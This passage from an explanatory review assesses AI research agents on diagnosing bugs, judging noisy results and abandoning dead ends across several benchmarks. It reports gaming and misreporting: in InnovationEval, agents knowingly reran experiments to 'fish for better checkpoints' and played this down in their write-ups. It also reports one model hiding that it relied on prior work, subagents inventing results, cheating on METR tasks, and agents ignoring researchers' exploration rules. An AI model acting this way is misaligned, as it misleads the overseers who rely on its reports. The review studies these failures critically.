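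In one case, a job on eight machines failed with a visible out-of-memory error, but nothing in the logs showed which operation was responsible. The agent saw that each GPU in the last group had requested hundreds of gigabytes at once while processing data with unusually long rows. It reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. It then read the code and suspected one step of the attention calculation. A formula for that step's memory use exactly matched all 16 logged requests.

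Wen and colleagues report finding the cause of every problem, and 50 of the 61 diagnoses reached the code itself. This shouldn't be read as a 100% success rate for agents, because the paper defines a problem as one root cause on one framework, so a fault whose cause nobody found could hardly have been counted. The count also leaves out faults that every check missed.

A human reviewer is also involved throughout, approving the agent's plan, deciding on important changes such as an unplanned rerun, and confirming each problem after a second agent has rebuilt the finding from the raw records. If the agent runs out of hypotheses that a single job can test, the reviewer decides what to do next. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer had to do this, so their results are for a team of agents and people with good instruments.

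### Locating silent errors in a running model

Ekka comes closer to measuring what agents can do by themselves. It diagnoses silent errors in inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. Companies run models with specialised software such as vLLM and SGLang, which is fast but complicated. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on one benchmark. vLLM had applied a restricted form of attention to every layer, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

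A slower, simpler implementation of the same model usually exists, and Ekka uses it as a reference. It runs both versions on the same prompts and records the output of each component. The agent then does three things:

1. It matches the components of the two versions. One version may combine three operations that the other performs separately.
2. It writes code to rearrange the recorded numbers so that they line up.
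3. It compares the numbers in the order the components ran and looks for the first lasting difference.

Small differences are normal, since both versions round their numbers. Ekka compares the suspect version with the reference using the ratio

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the suspect version's output, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the suspect version has only ordinary rounding error, R is close to 1. In tests, R was at most 1.41 for 99% of healthy components and ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000 for faulty ones. Ekka uses a threshold of 1.5 and looks for the first component after which R stays high, because a fault also disturbs everything downstream.

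The benchmark contains 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang. For comparison, Gu and colleagues gave two general coding agents the original bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the problem. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each could name three suspect components.

| System | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Ekka | 80% | 88% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | About 52% | About 64% |
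| OpenCode | About 46% | About 58% |

The figures for the two coding agents are based on reading the paper's reported improvements as percentage points. On that reading, the right-hand column corresponds to 15, 11 and 10 of the 17 bugs. The sample is small, but the comparison is fair because the bugs and the underlying model were the same.

Ekka's accuracy depends on both its structure and its tools. On a subset of nine bugs, it was correct 84% of the time on one attempt. This fell to 47% when Gu and colleagues removed the step that checks whether components are matched correctly, and to 39% without the tools and examples that help the agent line up the numbers. A careless comparison can produce differences unrelated to the bug.

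A diagnosis cost just under $30 on average. Ekka also diagnosed four errors that were still unsolved, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. One of these errors also appears in the 17-bug benchmark. In another, SGLang was generating images with garbled text, which Ekka traced to a normalisation step that ran after each round of image generation.

Ekka has a narrower job than a researcher because it only has to name the component at fault, not find the line of code or repair it. The benchmark leaves out bugs that Gu and colleagues couldn't reproduce on their hardware. Ekka also isn't suited to faults that depend on the timing of requests, because these may not produce the same difference twice.

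### When there is no reference

Ekka and most of Plumbline's checks need a correct answer to compare with, which limits how much they can help with new research. Plumbline couldn't run its architecture check on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because no suitable reference implementation existed yet. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has no reference either, and nobody knows how well the layer should perform, so if accuracy is a few points low, the cause may be a bad idea rather than a bug.

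Much of the program around a new idea is still ordinary, though. An agent testing a new learning-rate schedule can't look up what the final loss should be, but it can check that reloading a saved model restores the same weights, or that the rate at each step matches the formula. It could also choose parameters that make the new schedule identical to the old one and see whether the results agree. None of these tests would catch the wrong validation constants in the worked example, but sending one photograph through both paths would, also without an outside reference. Many of Plumbline's silent problems were in ordinary parts of the program like these.

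### Noticing, locating or testing the explanation

Low scores on diagnosis could come from any of the three parts of the job, and most of the evidence doesn't separate them.

| Evidence | Noticing the fault | Locating it | Testing the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Supplied with the question | Part of a single score | Part of a single score, if graded at all |
| MLToolBench | Left to the agent, with tools | Not scored | Not scored |
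| Plumbline | Fixed rules decide | Agent and reviewer, without a success rate | Agent and reviewer, without a success rate |
| Ekka | Supplied in the bug report | Scored separately | Not scored |

Only Ekka clearly measures how well agents locate a fault, which is one part of diagnosis. An agent that knows a fault exists can usually locate it by systematically comparing the run with a good reference. Without that comparison, general coding agents using the same model located the fault about half the time, even with three guesses.

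Noticing that a run has failed is probably a bigger problem in unsupervised research than locating the fault, although the evidence is less direct. The ResearchGym agent whose store of generated experience stayed empty could have found the fault by checking the store's size in its logs. Similarly, agents in an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite flagged plausible wrong values much less often than explicit errors. OpenAI's debugging evaluation includes six tasks in which the agent has to rediscover bad behaviour or a faulty environment without being told what to look for, but Astra's overall score of 78.05% doesn't show how it did on those six.

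There is almost no evidence on how well agents test their explanations of a failure. An agent may blame the right component by guessing, or blame the wrong one when a single controlled rerun could have revealed the mistake. None of these benchmarks separately scores whether the agent chooses that rerun. The masking experiment in MLToolBench comes closest, because it shows that agents can run a test and then make little use of the result. An agent may also diagnose a fault correctly and leave it in place, which is a failure of reporting rather than diagnosis.

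A better experiment would plant the same fault in three versions of a task. In the first, the agent would only be asked to train an image classifier. In the second, it would be told that validation accuracy was four points too low. In the third, it would be told that someone suspected the normalisation constants, and it would have to establish whether they explained the whole gap. Some runs should contain no fault, so that an agent couldn't do well by reporting one every time.

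The step at which an agent fails affects what would help it. As an illustration, suppose one agent notices 40% of faults, locates 80% of those and correctly tests 90% of its explanations, while another manages 90%, 40% and 80% on the same steps. Both complete about 29% of diagnoses. The first would benefit most from automatic checks that run whether or not it suspects a fault, and the second from a reference like Ekka's.

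## Interpreting noisy results

Even when the code is correct, two runs of the same method rarely get the same score. An agent therefore has to judge whether the gap between two methods' scores is larger than chance would produce. Agents sometimes credit a useless method with a gain after a lucky run, and they sometimes drop a good method after an unlucky one.

### How many runs a comparison needs

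Suppose each method's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two-thirds of runs land within 1 point of the method's average. If an agent runs the baseline and a new method once each, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. The new method will score at least 1 point higher 24% of the time even if it is no better than the baseline, and it will score lower 24% of the time even if its average is 1 point higher.

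Picking the best of several runs makes false gains much more likely. If an agent runs a method ten times and reports only the highest score, that score will on average be 1.5 points above the method's true level. The same inflation occurs if the agent tries ten useless variants of the baseline once each and keeps the one with the highest score.

Averaging over seeds solves the problem, but it takes a lot of runs. For a true difference δ and a standard deviation σ, the number of runs needed for each method is about

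n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The 1.96 is the threshold, in standard errors, that chance alone would cross only 5% of the time. The 0.84 adds enough margin for a real difference to cross the threshold 80% of the time, which is called the power of the test. With σ and δ both equal to 1 point, n is about 16, so the comparison takes 32 runs. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many.

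| Runs of each method | Chance of detecting a true 1-point gain | Points by which the best run exceeds the method's true level, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 35% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 61% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 81% | 1.8 |

The middle column applies when the agent already knows the standard deviation. If the agent has to estimate it from the same six runs, its chance of detecting the gain with three seeds falls from 23% to about 16%.

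With three seeds per method, a real 1-point gain fails the test at least 77% of the time, so a failed test is very weak evidence against the method. The measured gap must be at least 1.6 points to pass the test, so an agent that detects the 1-point gain will overstate it by at least 60%.

Repeated runs can make a result more or less accurate, depending on how the agent uses them. Averaging ten runs gives a standard error of 0.3 points, while reporting the best of the ten overstates the result by 1.5 points.

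### How noisy real experiments are

A standard deviation of 1 point is optimistic for some experiments. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) repeated an automated search for better prompts with two or three seeds on each of four tasks, using two language models. The standard deviations ranged from 0.8 to 5.1 points. On one question-answering task, the standard deviation was 4.0 points for both models, so an agent would need about 250 runs per method to detect a 1-point gain reliably. These standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from only two or three seeds.

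*SERA* (2026), a project on training coding agents, found cases where different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was best. Improvements in coding-agent training are typically 1–3%. The project recommends at least three seeds per method and treats any difference smaller than twice the run-to-run variation as preliminary. With three seeds, a researcher would detect a difference of exactly twice that variation about 69% of the time. Three seeds is therefore a reasonable minimum when effects are large, but small effects require many more.

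Agents can also measure the wrong kind of noise. Researchers often calculate an error bar from the number of questions in a test, which accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model repeatedly with the same data, settings and number of steps, changing only the seed, and found that variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. An agent that calculates a confidence interval from one trained model can therefore be much too confident, even if its arithmetic is right.

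Some gains are large enough to be clear despite the noise. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 repeat its whole attempt at several scientific machine-learning problems. On one problem, the four attempts improved on the baseline by 6.1%, 5.8%, 6.4% and 6.2%. On another, the changes were 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%. A single attempt would have been enough to establish the first gain but not the second, and an agent can't tell which case it is in without a rough idea of how much results vary between attempts.

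Some recent harnesses use a fixed rule, rather than the agent's judgment, to decide whether to accept an improvement. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that all build on one shared best version, so a version accepted because of a lucky run would distort every later comparison. The harness estimates the standard deviation σ of repeated runs and immediately accepts any improvement larger than 2σ. If the improvement is smaller, it repeats the run with a new seed and accepts the change only if the second run also beats the current best.

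If the current best version's recorded score is accurate, a change with no effect has about a 26% chance of passing this check, compared with 50% under a rule that accepts any improvement. A change that makes the method worse by one standard deviation has a 2.6% chance, compared with 16%. One extra run removes most harmful changes, but many that have no effect still pass. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a similar rule for aerospace control problems. Its harness measures seed noise before accepting any gain, then repeats the agent's best run with new seeds.

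### InnovationEval: searching for a new training method

In InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received a large budget of 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to think of ideas, choose their own experiments, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. They had no internet access.

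Epoch compared the two models' results with those of a paper neither had seen, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model learns from a single number per attempt. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), also uses text that explains why an attempt failed, such as a program's error message. It turns this text into a much more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

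Neither agent discovered anything comparable. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. If the baseline had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol would have scored 53.5 on the generous assessment and 51.5 on the stricter one.

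Both agents inflated their results by exploiting random variation. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a high score by luck. Each run also produces several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so picking the best one across many runs adds even more chances.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think this was probably grader-fitting, but leave open how much was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Confusion about the statistics seems the least likely of these, at least for Fable 5, because it described its reruns accurately.

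The agents disclosed little of this in their write-ups. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its measurements, and Sol left them out. Both described their new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect. They also barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had relied on it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading them.

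The reruns could have been useful, since careful researchers repeat runs with new seeds to measure noise. If the agents had reported the average and the number of runs, their results would have been more trustworthy without using any more GPU-hours.

Epoch then tested whether agents would do better if they already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had designed the task, and both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO", but it did not mention SDPO or acknowledge that its own method was based on earlier work. Epoch attributes most of Astra's score to memorisation.

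Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, although that change added little to the score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not the agents' only problem.

Fable 5.1 may have rejected a method that works. The original paper reported large gains from SDPO, so the agent's negative results probably came from a fault in its implementation, unsuitable settings or too few runs. An agent inventing a method would have no published result to compare against and could easily conclude that the idea was bad.

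These results come from one research problem, and Owen and Bye describe them as early. The human standard is also high because SDPO was a success that its inventors chose to publish. Many human projects with the same budget would presumably have found nothing. But a low success rate would not justify the inflated scores, which are the more worrying result for anyone who wants to use an agent's findings.

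### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* tests whether agents can answer a research question correctly, whereas in InnovationEval they were trying to raise a score. Its 30 main tasks come from published studies of how language models behave. The agent receives a question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not the original experimental design or conclusion. It has to design an experiment, run it and write down what it found.

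In one task, an agent must determine how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is near the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. An agent that tests only the start and the middle would miss the rise in accuracy near the end, however many times it repeated the experiment.

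A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into separate claims and compares them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the published finding supports, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three of an agent's five claims are correct, and together they cover three of the four published claims, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 67%.

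The agents did poorly in tests run mostly in August 2025. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 averaged 46.7, Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9, and the two OpenHands agents averaged 37.9 and 31.9. Scores also varied widely between attempts at the same question. On a question about whether models can tell when someone is evaluating them, Claude Code's three attempts averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and one zero would give.

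For each wrong or missing claim, a language model read the complete transcript and identified whether the first error occurred in planning the research, writing the code, running the experiments or drawing conclusions. The researchers then checked its labels. Most errors came from planning and drawing conclusions, and the pattern was broadly similar for all four agents.

In one task about racial bias in medicine, a planning error ruined the agents' analysis. In the original study, researchers removed every sign of race from clinical notes, then added back a single race label and compared the language model's predictions. Because the notes were otherwise identical, any difference in the predictions had to come from the label. The agents added race labels to notes that still contained other clues about the patient's race. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero on this task, and no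 agent scored above 34.2.

Running more seeds would not have helped, because averaging only reduces random variation, while the mistake in the notes affects every run in the same way. Repeating the experiment many times could have made an agent very confident in a wrong answer.

When agents reported false findings, they usually contradicted the published result rather than overgeneralising it. Contradictions made up 66% to 71% of the false claims from the three stronger agents, and overgeneralisations at most 13%. Plausible alternatives that the original study did not support made up 5% to 11%. Some of those could be genuine discoveries, but there are too few to explain the low scores.

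Planning errors may be a less dominant cause of failure in research that needs more computing. The main tasks in *FIRE-Bench* can run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and none requires large-scale model training. On ten additional tasks from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks, all three agents tested averaged below 25. Implementation and execution became the main source of failure on the more demanding of these tasks. Current models would probably do better on both sets, but Fei and colleagues found the same split in AutoResearchEval a year later, with more failures in analysis than in execution.

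### Misread plots and abandoned runs

Researchers often look at plots and partial results to decide what to do next, and agents now do this too. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents do this in neuroscience rather than machine learning. The agents had to work out from videos of fruit flies how activating certain neurons with light changes the way the flies walk.

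Two of the pipeline's seven stages allow a useful comparison. In body tracking, the agent must follow several flies through a video without correct answers to check against. In keypoint tracking, it must locate 21 points on each fly's body, and it has labelled examples and a score. The table covers trials in which the agent produced more than one version of its solution.

| | Body tracking, without a score | Keypoint tracking, with a score |
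|---|---|---|
| Trials | 8 | 11 |
| Final version worse than an earlier one | 6 | 2 |
| Final version worse than the first | 4 | 0 |

The agents never passed the body-tracking task, but most of them solved keypoint tracking reliably, and some matched or beat the scientists' solution. Body tracking is also a harder vision problem, so the missing score can't explain the whole difference. But the missing score probably explains why the agents so often submitted a worse solution than one they already had.

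The agents inspected many plots and video frames during body tracking, but this rarely helped. Horstmann and colleagues sorted these inspections by outcome and identified three kinds of failure: the plot lacked the information the agent needed, the agent missed or misread a real fault, or the agent saw the fault but explained it away as harmless. In every task where agents looked at images, these failures together outnumbered the inspections that led to a correct repair. One agent submitted a solution that marked every detected fly in the wrong place and often detected flies where there were none.

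Agents also drew conclusions from runs that had barely started. One stopped training a keypoint model after three passes through the data because it thought the model had "plateaued". It then switched to an approach that did worse at first, but let that one continue. In four other cases, an agent stopped a run because it mistook total processor time for elapsed time and believed the run had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it had.

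In the final stage, the agent has to test whether the light changed walking behaviour in each of ten genetic lines of flies, compared with a control group. Supplying correct data for all the earlier stages improved scores a lot, and Opus 4.6 then solved the task in both harnesses. When agents had to carry out the whole pipeline, they found only one of the 48 real effects across 12 attempts. This is some evidence that the agents could apply a statistical test, but that their own measurements were too poor for it to detect most of the effects.

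Weak vision may matter less in machine learning, because an agent usually reads a loss or an accuracy as a number. But a machine-learning agent can dismiss a fault it has seen, or stop one run early while giving another more time, just as easily as an agent in another field.

### Statistical judgement, the score or the budget

An agent could make these mistakes because it has poor statistical judgement, because it is pursuing a high score, or because it has too little compute to run enough seeds. Poor judgement should produce errors both for and against the agent's own method, while pursuing a high score should mostly produce errors that favour it. If compute is the problem, the errors should become rarer when the agent has enough compute for more runs.

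Poor judgement best explains why agents reject good ideas. Fable 5.1 had nothing to gain by giving up on SDPO, and the agent that stopped its keypoint model after three passes got worse results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in the six-day shadow evaluations quickly dropped promising directions after tests on low-quality or synthetic data. *FIRE-Bench* also supports this explanation, because its agents reached wrong conclusions even though they had no running score to improve.

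A larger study, reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, found a related weakness. In it, 936 agents each wrote a paper, mostly on language models and on agents themselves. Reviewers who didn't know which papers came from agents rated the agents' papers above human preprints for how well the claims fitted the evidence. But when only the text of their papers was under review, the agents frequently overstated null findings, treating a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none. This mistake is especially bad with three seeds.

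Agents seem to know statistics but have trouble applying them. Opus 4.6 passed the statistical stage of the fly pipeline when it had good data and clear instructions, and both agents in InnovationEval understood how repeated runs would affect their scores. Agents can also follow training logs quite well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, compared with 35% for launching them. But monitoring a run doesn't require deciding whether one method is better than another.

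Pursuit of the score explains the false gains in InnovationEval much better. The agents knew the reruns were misleading, and the errors favoured their own methods. Other evidence also points to this behaviour in Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated.

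The cheating made METR's measurements hard to interpret. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, it estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human about 11 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust. The test covered software tasks, so it doesn't show how often Sol misreports noisy experiments, but the cheating makes an innocent explanation of the reruns less convincing.

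A scoring rule that fixes the set of seeds, as in Prime Intellect's August speedrun, leaves an agent much less room to select a lucky result. It doesn't prevent the agent from rejecting a good idea before the final test.

A shortage of compute is a problem for large experiments, whether agents or people run them. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a project that trains research agents, gives no error bars because it did not have enough compute to repeat full training runs. The paper describes this as common for large-scale agent training.

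Suppose an agent has 3,000 GPU-hours, each run takes 20, and it wants to compare 20 new methods with a baseline. Running the baseline and every new method 16 times would take 6,720 GPU-hours. The agent could instead run each new method once, keep the best three, and then give those three and the baseline 16 fresh runs each, for a total of 1,680. But if one method is truly 1 point better and the other 19 give no improvement, the good one will reach the final three only about 46% of the time, so even a sensible agent with this budget would miss it more often than not.

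Still, agents often leave resources unused or waste them. Sol and Fable 5 had enough GPU-hours to run nearly identical training jobs repeatedly. Both agents in the shadow evaluations finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. The *FIRE-Bench* agents had eight GPUs and no strict time limit, yet most of their runs ended within an hour.

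*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how agents use resources. An agent must learn what a hidden judge prefers by submitting attempts and seeing their scores, and it can request only a limited number of scores. Most frontier models improved when they had more access to the judge, but by default they didn't make full use of it. Fable 5 was the best model with small budgets and then failed to improve with the largest one. This is a toy problem with no model training, so it is only indirect evidence about seeds. But it suggests that a larger compute budget alone would not lead agents to run the repetitions that a comparison needs.

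## Recognising and leaving dead ends

Once they have judged a result, agents are good at deciding what to do next if something has broken and needs repair, but bad at it if the idea itself may be wrong. They often drop a good idea after one weak test, then spend days on a poor one.

### Persist, repair or go back

A dead end is a line of work that will fail even with more effort. Backtracking means leaving it and returning to an earlier decision to make a different choice.

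Suppose an agent finds that its new learning-rate schedule does no better than the usual one. It can persist, for example by running more seeds. It can repair the experiment if it suspects the code never applied the schedule correctly. Or it can go back and test a different schedule or a different idea.

The agent should first work out how much the failure has changed the odds that the idea works. Suppose it gave the schedule a 30% chance of producing a real gain about as large as the variation between seeds. A test with three seeds per method would miss that gain 77% of the time, so a failed test lowers the chance only to about 25%. With 16 seeds per method, a failed test lowers it to about 8%, so only the larger test gives the agent a good reason to drop the idea.

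A long series of failures is also strong evidence of a dead end. Suppose a weak paper has a 50% chance of being fixable, and each round of revision succeeds 30% of the time on a fixable paper. After ten failed rounds, the chance that it is fixable falls below 3%.

Whether an agent should abandon an approach also depends on how much time it has left. If a new approach takes 40 hours, an agent with 100 hours left can try two, but an agent with 30 hours left can't finish one.

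### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested these decisions on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result like a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

With this design, the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is much less consistent. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted.

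The first question, called Personas, came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Training a language model to be more formal or more cautious shifts its weights in some direction. The agent had to test whether these shifts could be used to measure, combine and control a model's traits, and whether they affected a behaviour that the agent had not trained directly.

The second question, from a team that included University of Toronto researchers, concerned TabPFN, a model that predicts labels for new rows of a table from a set of labelled examples. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect harmful changes in the data but ignore harmless ones, without knowing the correct labels for the new rows. The alarm also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

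Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had a Linux machine, full web access, $3,000 in model credits and additional credits for GPUs. The researchers originally set a deadline of 120 hours and later extended it to six days. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any point. They could also delegate work to subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a referee and was given only the finished paper.

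People intervened three times. They patched a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to make them easier to read.

The graders rejected both papers. David Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject), and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). Both criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing hard to follow. Twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better beforehand, with a median of 30%.

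The agents had started well. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The Personas agent also found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor discovery that interested Africa.

### Repairing a machine or changing the plan

The agents were good at local recovery, which means clearing an obstacle while keeping the plan. In the TabPFN run, four rented GPU machines repeatedly crashed and restarted. The agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Later, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Across the runs, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

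The agents resolved every environment problem except one. OpenClaw mishandled the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the session, so the agents probably couldn't have repaired the fault themselves. The researchers' patch restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its project files 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. The agents' success with the other problems surprised most of the coauthors, nine of whom had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

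Some agents change their plan when they only need to fix a fault. Fei and colleagues describe an agent, running GLM-5.2, that wanted to use a strong pretrained model to restore images. The model took 73 seconds to process one small image and then hung, because jobs the agent had killed earlier were still tying up the GPU. The agent concluded instead that the model did not work properly on its new GPU. At one point it worked out the real cause and noted that the GPU was now clear, but it still submitted a weaker network it had trained itself. It had wasted about 100 commands, and its result fell slightly short of the best published one.

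An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake and repeated a step that had already failed. It couldn't process a large PDF made of images but kept trying to load it as images. The model's interface eventually rejected the request, and the run ended without a submission. Fei and colleagues argue that extracting only the PDF's text, or looking up its metadata, would have saved the run.

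### How the two runs spent their time

In the shadow evaluations, the agents made their most important decisions very early.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 42 hours planned, about 5 used | Continued into the second day, but the agent chose its main finding 40 hours ahead of plan |
| Early rejections | The planned main claim, after an early test | Six approaches within 14 hours |
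| Model credits used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Agent's own final verdict | Below weak accept | Weak reject |
| Grader's score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods. The first gave some basic positive results, so the agent settled on it and never tested the other two. It then tested its most ambitious claim, that trained traits would carry over to untrained behaviour. An early test found no effect, and the agent dropped the claim. It used far more compute to confirm the negative result on several models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

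The agent may have dropped its best idea because of poor data. Africa noted that the agent's training sets were small and that it had written many of the examples itself or generated them with a model. He thought this was largely why the agent failed to produce the misbehaviour it was looking for, which is difficult to produce anyway.

The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no signal from inside the model could provide a better alarm, and wrote a paper about this negative result. Nguyen called the argument a "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal will fail. But he wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent may have been right to drop each one, but it was wrong to stop searching so early.

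The agent also relied too much on artificial data, mostly real tables that it altered to imitate a change in conditions. The paper's fallback alarm, which does not use the model's internals, scored 0.76 on these artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Tests on real changes would have been a better guide to which ideas deserved more work.

Both agents tested their most ambitious idea first and rejected ideas readily, so they discarded their best ideas early and were left with the least interesting ones. Africa wrote in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

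The researchers had seen the same haste in pilot runs and tried to prevent it by telling the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged these rules early on and later ignored them. The researchers' suggested explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that agents estimate poorly how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly.

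The Personas agent finished with nearly $2,000 of its model credits unspent and the TabPFN agent with about $1,800, so neither was short of money. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee rejected the paper again.

### Criticism answered with caveats

The referee subagent never recommended accepting either agent's paper in fifteen rounds of revision. The TabPFN agent received a weak reject in all ten of its rounds. Repeated rejections should make an agent doubt its whole approach, but both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

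The referee had often found the right problems. Africa complained that the five traits in the Personas paper looked hand-picked, and the referee had also called them that, as well as "the friendliest possible case" for the method. Nguyen objected that the TabPFN agent had drawn a general conclusion from a few failed signals. The referee had also noted that negative results for six hand-designed statistics did not prove that conclusion.

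The agents struggled to tell which criticisms mattered most, and gave similar weight to the fatal flaws and the many small ones that the referee listed. They also paid too much attention to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The referee was too generous, mostly giving weak rejects to papers that the experts rejected outright. Harsher verdicts might have prompted the agents to make bigger changes.

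The referee's record doesn't show that it can recognise good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have been right every time.

Both agents could have started again by opening a subagent with no knowledge of the failed approaches. They rarely did, although they routinely used subagents for other work. When the researchers extended the deadline by a day, the Personas agent tried a new method, but the nine-hour test on three GPUs failed decisively. The extra day left time for at most two such tests, while the agent had time for about twelve when it gave up its ambitious claim within the first ten hours.

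The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to keep going. They had to produce a paper and had no option to report finding nothing worth publishing, which gave them a reason to turn a failed search into a paper about a negative result. But this doesn't explain why they stopped searching so early.

### Leaving too early and staying too long

Agents in AutoResearchEval also made both kinds of mistake. An agent running Qwen3.7-Max built a simulation of people and AI systems processing archives. The simulation gave a usable result that contradicted the agent's first hypothesis. The agent then decided that its measure was flawed and built a second simulation, which ran too slowly. The agent was still simplifying this one when the run ended and never submitted an answer.

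Another Qwen3.7-Max agent stayed with its first idea for too long. It was studying how batteries age and had read a paper on diagnosing ageing by fitting curves to a battery's voltage. The agent noted that this method worked but chose to simulate how ageing depends on operating conditions. When the simulation contradicted its hypothesis, the agent reinterpreted the result and never returned to the curve-fitting method. Choosing a different question was reasonable in an open-ended task, but the contradictory result was a good opportunity to reconsider that choice.

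A third agent, running Gemini 3.5 Flash, tried 15 settings of the same six-parameter controller and kept the best. It never tried a different kind of controller, although a substantial error remained.

Fei and colleagues use three labels for a failure to change plans: adjusting small settings when the agent needs a broader search, stopping too early, and persisting at a dead end. Together these account for only 11% of the depth failures, or about 3% of all the failures their judge recorded. The true share is uncertain because the judge had to decide whether a better path existed, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in such labels.

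Every run also had a fixed limit on time and tokens, and this pressure may have caused some of the early stopping. It can't explain why the agents narrowed their search in the shadow evaluations, where they still had days left.

Agents can return to old ideas when they have a reliable score, as the best agents did in Prime Intellect's August speedrun. They could check fairly quickly whether they were right with a new training run. The shadow evaluations had no such score, so the agents had to judge whether an old idea was worth trying again.

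### An agent that found the right problem and left it

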